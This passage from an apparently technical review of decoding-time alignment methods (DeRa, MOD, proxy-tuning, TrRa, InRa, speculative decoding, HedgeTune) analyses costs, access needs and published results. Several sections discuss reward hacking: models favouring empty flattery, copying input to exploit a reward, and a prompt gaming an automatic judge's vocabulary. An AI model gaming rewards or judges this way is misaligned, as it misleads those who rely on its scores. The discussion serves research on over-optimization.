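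| Frozen 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.495 |
| Best of 7 responses | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.471 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.506 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.396 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 0.163 |

(ARGS is an earlier method that adds a reward to each token's logit.)

Swiss-Knife has the best balanced score, but the reason is unclear. The small instruction-tuned model generates all of Swiss-Knife's text, while the frozen 7B model generates its own. Karmakar and colleagues did not test the small model alone, so some or all of the improvement may come from using a different model to generate the text.

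There is also little sign that the weights steered the text. As the weights varied, Swiss-Knife's balanced score changed by 0.028, while the frozen model's changed by 0.030 even though that model ignores the weights. The honesty score was lowest, at 0.649, when honesty had all the weight. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the steering is weak.

The balanced score is unfair to rewarded soups because it penalizes the method for following the weights. With all the weight on harmlessness, rewarded soups reached a safety of 0.998 and a quality of 0.408, which is roughly what a user who chose those weights asked for, but the balanced score fell to 0.543. At equal weights, where the balanced score is a suitable measure, rewarded soups scored 0.763 and Swiss-Knife scored 0.800.

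MOD's poor result looks like an experimental error. MOD refused two thirds of the prompts, and its quality stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 at every setting. With all the weight on one objective, MOD and rewarded soups both reduce to the model tuned for that objective, so they should perform alike if they use the same adapters. But with all the weight on helpfulness, MOD's quality was 0.363 and rewarded soups' was 0.714. Either the two methods used different adapters or at least one of them wasn't working as intended, so the low score is not good evidence against MOD.

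## What does it cost to run, and how can the cost be cut?

Mixing predictions moves computation from training, which happens once, to use, where the extra models run for every token generated.

DeRa runs two models for each token and keeps both in memory. Each model also needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far to avoid recomputing them at every step. MOD needs a model and a cache for each objective. Shi and colleagues' mixture of three Tülu models, for example, used 33 billion parameters for each token.

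A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so DeRa, which holds two models in memory, takes 28 GB. If each model has 32 layers and stores two lists of 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, its cache grows by about 0.5 MB per token and reaches 2.1 GB after 4,000 tokens. For one user, the cache is small compared with the parameters. A server handling 50 conversations of that length at once needs 105 GB of cache for one model and 210 GB for two.

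The two models can run at the same time on separate chips, which shortens the wait but doubles the hardware. For a busy service with a single fixed λ, retraining therefore soon takes less compute than DeRa. If the service uses 100 GPUs to generate text, DeRa needs another 100. In just over three days, those extra GPUs use as much compute as a 320 GPU-day training run like that of Stiennon and colleagues. Mixing the models makes more sense for short tests, light use, or settings that change from one request to the next.

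Storing each parameter in fewer bits also saves memory. Liu and colleagues loaded both models at 4 bits per parameter for their chat demonstration. At that precision, two 7-billion-parameter models take about 7 GB, half as much as one takes at 16 bits. But rounding the parameters adds errors to the logits, and at λ = 5 the mixture multiplies the aligned model's errors by 5 and the reference model's by −4.

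### What access does it require?

At every step, the software must get a score from each model for every token in the vocabulary and make all the models continue the same text. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because each model's log-probabilities differ from its logits by the same amount for every token. Scores for only the most likely tokens aren't enough, since a large λ can favor a token that is unlikely under both models. The models must also share a tokenizer.

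OpenAI's hosted models don't appear to offer this access. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, as of October 2026, parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities are not supported with reasoning models. In another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user gets the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, but OpenAI plans to shut that model down on October 23, 2026. Forum posts are weak evidence of what a company supports, but 20 tokens would be too few anyway. OpenAI's list also doesn't include any version of a model from before preference tuning that could serve as the reference.

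Developers who run published models on their own hardware can get the full scores. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, lets them add code called a logits processor. According to vLLM's *Logits Processors*, this code receives the raw logits for every request and every token in the vocabulary, and can change them before softmax. But these logits come from the model vLLM is running, so the developer still has to supply the second model's logits.

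Getting the logits out of vLLM is harder. A reply in the forum thread *How to obtain the logits of LLM* states that the public interface returns log-probabilities for generated tokens but not the full logits, and recommends editing the source code. Mixing inside vLLM is also easy to get wrong. When every request uses greedy decoding, vLLM skips any processor whose author has declared that it never changes the top token. Mixing can change the top token, so the author of a mixing processor must declare that it can.

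According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, vLLM loads these logits processors at startup, and extra arguments can then switch them on for individual requests. The same arguments could also pass a value of λ.

### Sharing or merging parameters

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) save most of the memory that a second set of parameters would need, because one copy of the large matrices can serve as the reference model without the adapter and as the aligned model with it. Zhu and colleagues compared full tuning with adapters of two sizes, or ranks, on Qwen2.5-7B.

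| Tuning method | Parameters trained | Training time | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7,264 million | 3 h 35 min | 25.20 | 45.50 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 308 million | 1 h 50 min | 24.97 | 42.50 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 19 million | 1 h 50 min | 22.04 | 41.50 |

With the larger adapters, MOD with three objectives would need about 8.2 billion parameters instead of 21.8 billion. In this test, the larger adapters nearly matched full tuning on AlpacaEval but scored 3 points lower on Arena-Hard. Adapters don't reduce the number of passes or caches. However, a chip that generates text for a single user often spends most of its time reading parameters from memory, and two passes through a shared base can share those reads. The second pass may therefore add little time on a lightly used machine but a lot on a busy one.

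Decoding with merged parameters needs only one forward pass per token and one cache. For DeRa, the merged parameters are θ_ref + λ · (θ_aligned − θ_ref). If the aligned model is the reference model with an adapter, merging amounts to multiplying the adapter's output by λ, so requests with different λ can still share the base model.

Liu and colleagues tested merging on Zephyr-7B, a published chat model tuned with DPO at β = 0.1. They varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and GPT-4 graded the answers to MT-Bench questions. Merging the parameters gave worse results than mixing the logits. For small parameter changes, the largest part of the difference between the two methods' logits is proportional to λ(λ − 1). This part is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and its magnitude is eight times as large at λ = 2 as at λ = 0.5. Merging is therefore most attractive for interpolation, where λ is between 0 and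 1.

### Applying the change from small models to a large one

If only a small model has gone through preference tuning, a developer can still apply what it learned to a large one. The software adds the change that tuning made to the small model's logits, times λ, to the large model's logits:

h_large + λ · (h_small,tuned − h_small,reference)

At λ = 1, this is proxy-tuning. In 2024, Mitchell and colleagues presented emulated fine-tuning, which uses the same idea and can also transfer the effects of tuning from a large model to a small one. They used it mainly to study which abilities come from a model's size and which come from fine-tuning. A separate team then tested proxy-tuning as a practical method, and Liu and colleagues describe its results as competitive with standard fine-tuning across various benchmarks.

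With one 70-billion-parameter model and two 7-billion-parameter models, generating each token uses 84 billion parameters, 20% more than the large model alone. DeRa with two 70-billion-parameter models would use 140 billion and would require tuning one of them first. But the formula gives the optimum for the large model only if the reward implied by the small pair is also right for the large model's responses. If tuning made the small model sound confident about facts it hadn't learned, the method would push the large model's responses toward the same overconfidence.

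### Training one model to copy the mixture

Training-time realignment (TrRa), from Zhu and colleagues, removes the extra cost of generation by training a single model to imitate DeRa at a chosen λ. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. Here the teacher is the mixture π̂ of the reference and aligned models, and the student starts as a copy of the reference model. For each token of the training texts, the loss is

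KL(π_student ‖ π̂)

After training, only one model, the student, has to run, but its λ is fixed. It also inherits DeRa's errors from mixing one token at a time, because it learns from DeRa's next-token probabilities.

The main test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, as the reference. The aligned model was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which its developers trained from that reference with 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. TrRa needed only 200 steps of 16 examples each. The problems came from two years of the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and from the easier MATH-500. Each model answered every problem eight times. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers, then the average number of tokens.

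| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average cut in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.00, 12,602 | 19.58, 12,278 | 80.23, 4,699 | – |
| DeepScaleR | 37.50, 8,520 | 30.41, 8,143 | 85.20, 3,030 | 33.86% |
| TrRa, λ = 0.5 | 38.33, 10,678 | 28.75, 10,254 | 83.70, 3,734 | 17.42% |
| TrRa, λ = 1.5 | 41.25, 8,091 | 30.83, 7,353 | 85.20, 2,982 | 37.48% |
| TrRa, λ = 2 | 37.50, 7,441 | 28.33, 6,498 | 84.98, 2,897 | 42.11% |
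| TrRa, λ = 5 | 31.25, 6,297 | 27.50, 5,652 | 83.95, 2,844 | 47.83% |
| TrRa, λ = 10 | 29.58, 6,004 | 25.00, 5,174 | 81.58, 2,713 | 50.83% |
| TrRa, λ = 2, repeated once | 29.17, 5,631 | 25.00, 4,434 | 81.35, 2,599 | 54.63% |
| TrRa, λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.58, 4,294 | 15.42, 3,887 | 75.93, 2,483 | 60.48% |

Zhu and colleagues claim in their abstract a 54.63% cut in tokens "without any performance degradation". The figure averages cuts of 55%, 64% and 45% on the three tests. The claim is roughly right when this student is compared with the reference model, since its accuracy was 0.8 points lower on AIME 2024, 5.4 points higher on AIME 2025 and 1.1 points higher on MATH-500. But DeepScaleR was more accurate than the student on all three tests, by 8.3, 5.4 and 3.9 points. The student therefore lost all of DeepScaleR's accuracy gain on AIME 2024, half of it on AIME 2025 and most of it on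 MATH-500.

The student at λ = 1.5 offers a better compromise. It used fewer tokens than DeepScaleR and was at least as accurate on every test. But its lead on AIME 2024 is only 9 correct answers out of 240, which could be chance. Some of the gains over the reference model may also come from a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. The reference model averaged more than 12,000 tokens on the AIME, so it probably hit that limit on many problems, and a model that reasons more briefly can finish more of them.

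Repeating TrRa means using the student as the new aligned model and keeping the same reference. In theory, repeating it once at λ = 2 is equivalent to using λ = 4, because it doubles a change that was already doubled. Yet the resulting student wrote shorter answers than the one trained at λ = 10. Distillation evidently didn't reproduce the mixtures exactly, so a student's λ is only a rough guide to its strength. A student trained at λ = 1 should behave like DeepScaleR, so comparing the two would have measured this error, but the results don't include such a student.

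### Getting both sets of logits from one model

Zhu and colleagues' other method, inference-time realignment (InRa), keeps λ adjustable. It places a copy of the model's bottom layer before the original layers and trains only the copy. A layer adds its output to its input, so setting the copy's final matrices to zero makes it pass its input through unchanged at first, and training starts from the original model's behavior.

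During generation, the software sends the text along two paths, one through the added layer and one that skips it. Both paths continue separately through all the original layers, and the software combines their logits with λ, as in DeRa. For Qwen2.5-7B, the added layer has 222 million parameters, about 3% of the model, and took 50 minutes to train. At λ = 1, the model with this layer roughly matched a fully tuned one on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

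InRa saves parameters and training time, but each token still requires nearly two full passes. The cache also doubles, and Zhu and colleagues report lower throughput in vLLM without giving a figure. Merging the paths in an early layer would avoid most of the second pass, but the model often produced strings of exclamation marks when Zhu and colleagues tried this.

The next table gives detailed results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the reasoning test described earlier, in which λ = 0 meant slow thinking and λ = 1 meant fast thinking. The cells again show accuracy and average tokens.

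| λ | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 55.00, 11,224 | 44.17, 10,867 | 88.98, 3,925 |
| 0 | 51.67, 10,576 | 36.67, 11,279 | 87.83, 3,667 |
| 0.25 | 47.50, 9,942 | 31.67, 9,003 | 87.95, 3,073 |
| 0.5 | 42.92, 8,718 | 30.00, 8,629 | 86.40, 2,291 |
| 0.75 | 11.25, 712 | 7.08, 608 | 70.85, 480 |
| 1 | 11.25, 619 | 7.50, 658 | 70.40, 440 |

Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the AIME answers shrink abruptly from thousands of tokens to hundreds, and accuracy drops sharply. A likely reason is that a few tokens at the start determine whether the model writes a long chain of thought at all.

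Longer reasoning can't fully explain the higher accuracy at λ = −0.25. The largest gain, 7.5 points, was on AIME 2025, where the answers became slightly shorter.

Intermediate values of λ don't save computation. On MATH-500, λ = 0.5 cut the average answer from 3,667 to 2,291 tokens, but each token takes two passes, for a total of 4,582. Running the original model alone would take fewer passes and give more correct answers. Only values near λ = 1 save a lot of computation, and at exactly λ = 1 the software can skip the second pass.

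The added layer may also generalize less well than full tuning. Zhu and colleagues tuned a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on MT-Bench, which asks a follow-up question after each answer. As λ rose from 0.5 to 2, the score for the first answer rose from 8.17 to 8.51, but the score for the second fell from 7.53 to 5.58. They blame the tuning data, which contained only single exchanges, but that can't be the only cause, because full tuning on the same data raised the second score from 7.01 to 7.80, and DeRa at λ = 2 raised it further to 8.28.

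### Speculative sampling

Speculative sampling speeds up generation without changing the distribution of the text. A fast draft model proposes several tokens, and a slower target model scores them all in one pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. If the draft model gives a proposed token probability q and the target model gives it p, the software accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model considered less likely than the target model did.

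*Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to mixtures by using the mixture's probability in place of p. The generated text then follows the mixture's distribution exactly, and either model can make the proposals. When one model checks the other's tokens, the same pass also predicts the next token, which the other model then checks as a new proposal. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes the approach under a newer name, Collaborative Decoding via Speculation.

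The speed-up depends on the acceptance rate α, the share of proposed tokens that the software accepts. If two equally fast models take turns proposing one token each, and α is the same for both, the formula from Fu and colleagues gives a speed-up of 2/(2 − α) over ordinary mixing. If the software accepts every proposal (α = 1), the speed-up is 2, and generation takes no longer than with one model.

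In the earlier example with "good", "promising" and "stellar", the software would accept 78% of the aligned model's proposals at λ = 2. If both models had that acceptance rate, generation would be 1.64 times as fast. At λ = 5, where the mixture nearly always produces "stellar", the acceptance rate falls to 10% and the speed-up to 1.05. Only 31% of the reference model's proposals would be accepted at λ = 2. Extrapolation is therefore harder to speed up as well as less accurate.

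In experiments, decoding ran 1.34 to 1.62 times as fast when averaging two models' probabilities, and 1.11 to 2.23 times as fast for contrastive decoding. The pair most like DeRa's, Llama-2-7B and a chat model made from it, Vicuna-7B, ran 1.41 to 1.58 times as fast. Those two models were averaged equally, which guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 50%, but DeRa's geometric mixtures have no such guarantee.

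Contrastive decoding is closer to DeRa's formula. Fu and colleagues subtracted μ times the small model's logits from the large model's. Under greedy decoding, this picks the same tokens as DeRa with λ = 1/(1 − μ). Their main setting, μ = 0.1, corresponds to λ ≈ 1.11, and their largest, μ = 0.5, to λ = 2. The speed-up shrank as μ grew but never disappeared. The draft models were much smaller than the target models, so two models of equal size might gain less. Fu and colleagues didn't test DeRa or MOD.

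#### A small tuned model as the draft

*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines speculative sampling with the idea behind proxy-tuning. A small model tuned with DPO proposes tokens for a large untuned one. Ordinary speculative sampling would reject most of these tokens because the large model hasn't learned the same preferences. With OPT-6.7B as the large model, tuning the small model cut the acceptance rate from 33% to 8%. The paper's method instead accepts a token with probability min(1, π_large/π_small), where π_small is the small model before DPO, and changes the rule for replacing rejected tokens to match.

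They claim that this samples from the exact optimum for the large model, but the proof leaves out a normalizing constant. Suppose the small model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 before DPO and 0.2 and 0.8 after. The large model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small model's after-to-before ratios, 0.4 and 1.6, and rescaling gives 0.69 and 0.31. The method samples the tokens with probabilities 0.84 and 0.16, so it applies only part of the change.

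Each cell in the table gives the average score from a separate reward model, followed by the time per response in seconds. Best-of-N generates 10 responses for Llama and 5 for the OPT models, and keeps the one with the highest reward.

| Large model | Ordinary sampling | Standard speculative sampling | Tuned draft model | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63, 6.5 | 5.74, 7.6 | 6.14, 10.7 | 6.37, 58.0 |
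| OPT-6.7B | 3.21, 5.5 | 2.00, 3.1 | 3.88, 7.8 | 3.28, 22.7 |
| OPT-13B | 3.13, 9.5 | 3.85, 14.9 | 4.06, 13.6 | 3.49, 69.4 |

The method took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling from the untuned model, but was much faster than best-of-N. Its gains in reward are less certain. Standard speculative sampling should score about the same as ordinary sampling, because it doesn't change the output distribution. Yet their scores differ by 1.21 points for OPT-6.7B and 0.72 for OPT-13B, about as much as the gains credited to the tuned draft model. With only one run per method, either chance or a fault in the implementation could explain such differences.

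## How can the regularization strength be chosen after training?

The usual way to choose β is to train a model at each of several strengths and keep the best. With DeRa, a developer can train one model and use λ to imitate the others:

1. Tune one model from the reference model at a single strength, such as β = 0.1.
2. Choose several values of λ. For Reddit summaries, Liu and colleagues used six, from 0.5 to 10.
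3. At each λ, generate responses to validation prompts, which played no part in training.
4. Score the responses with a measure other than the training reward, such as human ratings or a separate automatic judge.
5. Keep generating text at the best λ, or retrain a model at that strength only.

Generating at the best λ requires running two models for every token. Retraining at that λ requires another training run but produces a single model. A third option is to distill the mixture into one model. A retrained model doesn't always match the mixture, so the developer should test it before using it.

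### How much training does this save?

Manujith and colleagues needed about 336 GPU-hours to tune the image generator SDXL at one regularization strength. At that rate, a search over six strengths would take about 2,000 GPU-hours.

| Procedure | Training runs | GPU-hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at all six strengths | 6 | 2,016 | – |
| Train once, generate at the best λ | 1 | 336 | 83% |
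| Train once, retrain at the best λ | 2 | 672 | 67% |
| Train once, retrain at the best λ and at one value on either side | 4 | 1,344 | 33% |

The reported saving for N strengths, 1 − 1/N, leaves out any retraining. Including one retraining run reduces it to 1 − 2/N, so a search over three strengths saves 33% instead of 67%.

The sweep itself takes little time by comparison. Testing six values of λ on 1,000 prompts, with 500 tokens per response, means generating 3 million tokens, which takes 50 minutes at 1,000 tokens per second. Scoring the responses may take longer, especially if people do it.

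### Which strength to train first

Interpolation is more reliable than extrapolation, so it helps to train the first model with a penalty near the weak end of the range. Most of the other strengths then correspond to a λ below 1. Manujith and colleagues found that their approximations got worse the further the target strength was from the trained one, which is a reason not to start with an extremely weak penalty.

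The sweep only has to rank the candidates well enough for a developer to pick a good strength. We can check this for the SDXL model tuned at β = 2,000. The table compares the strength a developer would have picked from the adjusted models' scores with the best of the six retrained models.

| Measure | Strength picked | Score of the model trained there | Best score of any trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
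| PickScore | 2,000 | 0.2313 | 0.2314, at β = 1,000 |
| HPS v2 | 2,000 | 0.2921 | 0.2921, at β = 2,000 |
| CLIP | 2,000 or 8,000 | 0.3752 or 0.3751 | 0.3763, at β = 5,000 |

The developer would have lost at most 0.3% on any measure. But this was an easy test, because the starting model was already close to the best, and keeping it without any sweep would have worked just as well.

### Why the training reward can't be the judge

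Raising λ never lowers the average training reward of the exact mixture. A developer who judged by that reward would therefore always pick the largest λ in the sweep.

To see why, recall that the mixture's probability for a response is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(λ · r(x,y)/β). Raising λ by a tiny amount ε multiplies each probability by about 1 + ε · (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the current average reward. Responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. For any score g, the average therefore changes at the rate

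d/dλ E[g] = Cov(g, r) / β

where the covariance is taken over the responses that the mixture currently gives to a prompt. If g is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative. If g is the real quality, the average rises while better responses tend to have higher rewards, and falls once they tend to have lower ones. At a peak between the two, the covariance is zero.

In the earlier example with three responses, suppose the response with reward 1 is good, with a quality of 1. The response with reward 0 is poor and the one with reward 2 is empty flattery, so both have a quality of 0. The aligned model is the optimum at β = 1.

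| λ | Strength | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Quality peaks at λ ≈ 0.9, while the reward keeps rising. A weaker penalty amplifies every difference in reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that this leads to over-optimization only where the reward model ranks two outputs in the wrong order.

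Even the best λ doesn't correct a wrong reward. In the table, the good response's probability never exceeds 0.38, because changing λ only moves the model along one path between flattery and the reference model's behavior. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the KL penalty keeps a reward accurate by limiting how much the model can learn. It instead proposes changing the training to steer the model towards regions where the reward is accurate.

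### Choosing a separate judge

A separate judge can also have weaknesses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system whose prompt was revised automatically. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed an automatic judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. A sweep over six values of λ gives far less opportunity to exploit a judge than repeated revision does. But if the judge and the training reward both favor long or confident answers, the judge's scores will still lead to too large a λ.

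Chance also affects the choice. Suppose six settings are equally good and each win rate is estimated from 1,000 comparisons, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured win rate will exceed the true rate by about 2 points on average. The developer should therefore measure the chosen setting again on new prompts. If several settings are within the margin of error, the smallest λ is usually the safest choice because it keeps more of the reference model's behavior.

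### Zephyr-7B: giving up a little chat quality for mathematics

Liu and colleagues followed similar reasoning with Zephyr-7B, a chat model tuned at β = 0.1. In their MT-Bench sweep, the grades for mixed logits were close to their best at λ = 1, so a different strength seemed unlikely to improve the chat answers. But the grades were nearly flat between λ = 0.5 and 1, so a stronger penalty in that range would barely lower them and might preserve abilities that preference tuning tends to weaken, such as mathematics.

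They retrained the model at β = 0.2, the strength that corresponds to λ = 0.5. Its MT-Bench grade was 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original. If single grades have a standard deviation of 2, an average over 160 questions has a standard error of about 0.16, so the difference could be due to chance. They also ran the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, including GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

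| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of the other four | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 36.47 | 43.58 | 69.66 | 59.78 |
| Original, β = 0.1 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 71.30 | 59.23 |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 71.14 | 61.55 |

The original tuning had lowered the model's mathematics score by almost two thirds. The stronger penalty recovered 73% of that loss and kept 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the retrained model solved about 228 more than the originally tuned one, a difference far too large to be chance. The whole rise in the overall average came from mathematics, since the other five scores combined fell slightly.

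However, Liu and colleagues measured the mathematics gain on the retrained model, not on the mixture at λ = 0.5. The result shows that β = 0.2 was a better compromise for this model, but not that DeRa itself restores the lost ability. The sweep didn't include GSM8K and showed only that a stronger penalty would do little harm on the measures it did include. The team had a reason to try one because of what they already knew about preference tuning. Running GSM8K on the mixtures would have tested DeRa directly and might have revealed a better value than 0.5.

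A sweep should also test safety, which neither MT-Bench nor the leaderboard covers. Liu and colleagues asked mixtures of the two original Zephyr models how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0, the model gave instructions. At λ = 1/6, it refused to condone crime but then offered a general overview. At λ = 1, it advised strongly against the idea. At λ = 10, it still did, but it ran words together and lost coherence. Lowering λ to recover mathematics performance could also weaken refusals.

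### Reducing unsupported content

Liu and colleagues also ran the sweep on a writing task in which the model had to turn a list of arguments for and against something into natural prose without adding new points. They tuned a PaLM 2 model at β = 0.1 with a reward model that detects added content, then tried eight values of λ from 0.011 to 10.

One list about student loans included an argument that denying borrowers bankruptcy protection is unfair, and another that canceling the debt would not solve the problem of high college costs.

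| λ | Strength | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 9 | Fluent, but adds unsupported claims, such as that the debt weighs most on people with low incomes |
| 2 | 0.05 | States both arguments in prose and adds nothing |
| 5 | 0.02 | Copies both arguments word for word, with stray numbers and fragments of text |

Copying exploits this reward because a copied list contains no new points. The reward model had a ROC-AUC of 0.986 on ordinary examples, meaning that it would score a clean text above one with added content in 98.6% of such pairs. The reward was still over-optimized because it didn't measure whether the text read naturally. A judge of fluency would have caught the problem at λ = 5.

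The evidence is qualitative, since the paper shows responses to a single list and gives no rate of unsupported content for each λ. The datasets were also small. The reinforcement learning used 91 examples: 60 for training, 20 for validation and 11 for evaluation. The reward model's three sets contained 723, 242 and 223 examples, or 1,188 in all, although the paper gives the total as 1,888. The responses illustrate how too little and too much alignment can fail in different ways, but they don't establish that λ = 2 is a good setting for this task.

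### Estimating the best strength with HedgeTune

A sweep requires generating new text at every setting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) presents HedgeTune, a method that can estimate the best setting from one set of scored responses. It is mainly for best-of-n sampling from the reference model, where n has a similar role to λ because a larger n raises the reward and moves the output further from the reference model.

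Best-of-n is prone to the winner's curse. Just as the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the item's value, the response with the highest reward is often one that the reward model has scored too high. This becomes more likely as the number of responses grows.

HedgeTune works as follows for best-of-n:

1. Collect responses that have both a reward and a score from a trusted source, such as a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use.
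2. Replace each reward by its percentile u, a number from 0 to 1.
3. Estimate how the average trusted score changes as n increases. The probability density of the selected percentile is n · u^(n−1), so increasing n favors responses for which 1/n + log u is positive. At n = 10, these are the responses above roughly the 90th percentile.
4. Find the n at which the average stops rising, and round it to a whole number.

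In their toy example, the true quality of a response at percentile u is proportional to u¹² · (1 − u), scaled so that the best response has a quality of 1. Quality rises until the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the 100th. Their formula gives the following averages.

| n | Average percentile | KL from reference | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
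| 12 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 2.93 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 4.30 | 0.15 |

The best choice is 12 or 13 responses. With 200, the result is worse than taking a single response without any selection.

#### Is there only one peak?

HedgeTune looks for a single turning point, but average quality can have more than one. Suppose that responses with reward scores between the 60th and 95th percentiles are good, as are those in the top 0.05%, and that all others are bad. Best-of-n then gives a good response 35% of the time with n = 1, 69% with n = 6, 5% with n = 100 and 99% with n = 10,000, so average quality turns twice. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it turns at most once, whatever the true quality looks like, which therefore can't be right in general.

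The claim holds if quality rises and then falls as the reward increases, which is the usual pattern of over-optimization. Even then, average quality over many prompts can have several peaks, because different prompts may peak at different settings. A few values on either side of the one HedgeTune finds are therefore worth testing.

#### Experiments with imperfect rewards

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They made the reward agree with the true score except among the top responses, where they reversed the order. They then compared best-of-n with soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n candidates at random and favors those with high rewards by an adjustable amount. They measured the probability that the chosen response's true score beat a random response's by at least 10%. Even when the reward was wrong for only the top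 5% of responses, tuning how strongly soft best-of-n favored high rewards improved this probability by about 10% over best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates.

A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. The proxies were reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. The larger model's scores served as the true scores. When over-optimization occurred, a well-chosen n gave the highest true score. When optimizing the proxy always lowered the true score, the best choice was the unchanged reference model. Trial and error could also find good settings, so the benefit comes more from calibrating against a trusted score than from this algorithm.

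#### Applying the idea to DeRa

Khalaf and colleagues' condition for soft best-of-n is the one derived above, that the covariance between reward and quality is zero. They didn't test mixtures of logits, but the condition suggests a way to check a value of λ without a full sweep. The developer generates several responses to each prompt at that λ, scores their quality, and uses log(π_aligned/π_ref) in place of the reward. If quality tends to rise with this log-ratio among responses to the same prompt, a slightly larger λ should help; if it tends to fall, λ is already too large. The check is approximate because DeRa mixes the models one token at a time.

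### Calibrating with 200 examples

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends HedgeTune by tuning both the weight on the reward, which is the inverse of the regularization strength, and an exponent α on the reference model's probabilities, which acts as an inverse temperature. In DeRa's terms, this amounts to choosing the two models' logit coefficients separately instead of requiring them to sum to one.

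This method was tested on multiple-choice science questions with images, using 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for evaluation. The reference model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4% correctly when sampling. The reward was artificial, so the researchers could set how often it favored the right answer. With α fixed at 1 and no negative weights, which is essentially HedgeTune, the best weight fell to zero once the reward's accuracy was 40% or lower, about the level of random guessing. The reward then had no effect, and accuracy stayed at the reference model's level, whereas following the reward alone would have given 40% or less. When negative weights were allowed, a reward that was worse than guessing became useful again, because the answers it favored were probably wrong.

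A second test used GSM8K. Four small language models scored candidate answers written by one of them, and the weight given to each model's scores was calibrated on 200 problems. With Qwen2-1.5B writing the candidates, accuracy was 65.96% with calibrated weights and 55.96% with equal weights. The strongest of the four models, Phi-3.5-mini, reached 81.51% on its own, so using it directly would have been better. Still, the gain over equal weights suggests that a few hundred checked answers can be enough to set several weights. Software could check the answers in both tests, but qualities such as tact or honesty are harder to score reliably.

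Some methods make the choice of strength less critical. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) tested a more cautious selection rule than best-of-n on responses from Mistral-7B. The rule over-optimized less than best-of-n across a range of strengths β, but avoiding over-optimization entirely usually still required tuning β. In some cases, the reward model remained reliable for all responses, and best-of-n kept improving as n grew.

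## Can each user have their own settings?

The software uses λ and the objective weights only when it combines the models' logits, so both can differ between requests. A student could choose λ = 0.5 because full preference tuning has made a model worse at mathematics, while someone else on the same server keeps λ = 1. Liu and colleagues list control for individual users, prompts or tasks among DeRa's advantages. They point out that the developers of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B have already published pairs of models that DeRa could use. Each pair consists of a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned one, though, so λ would scale everything the model learned after pretraining.

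Because λ scales all the effects of tuning together, a user who lowers it to get a less chatty tone also weakens refusals. Objective weights can adjust tone and refusals separately, but only if the developer has a tuned model or a reward for each.

### Where the numbers come from

The simplest option is to let users set the weights themselves, by moving a slider or picking a preset such as "blunt" or "cautious". A developer can instead choose one set of weights by trying many on validation prompts, as Shi and colleagues suggest. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, object that such weights may not suit later prompts. They also cite studies in which demographic information did not reliably predict what individuals wanted.

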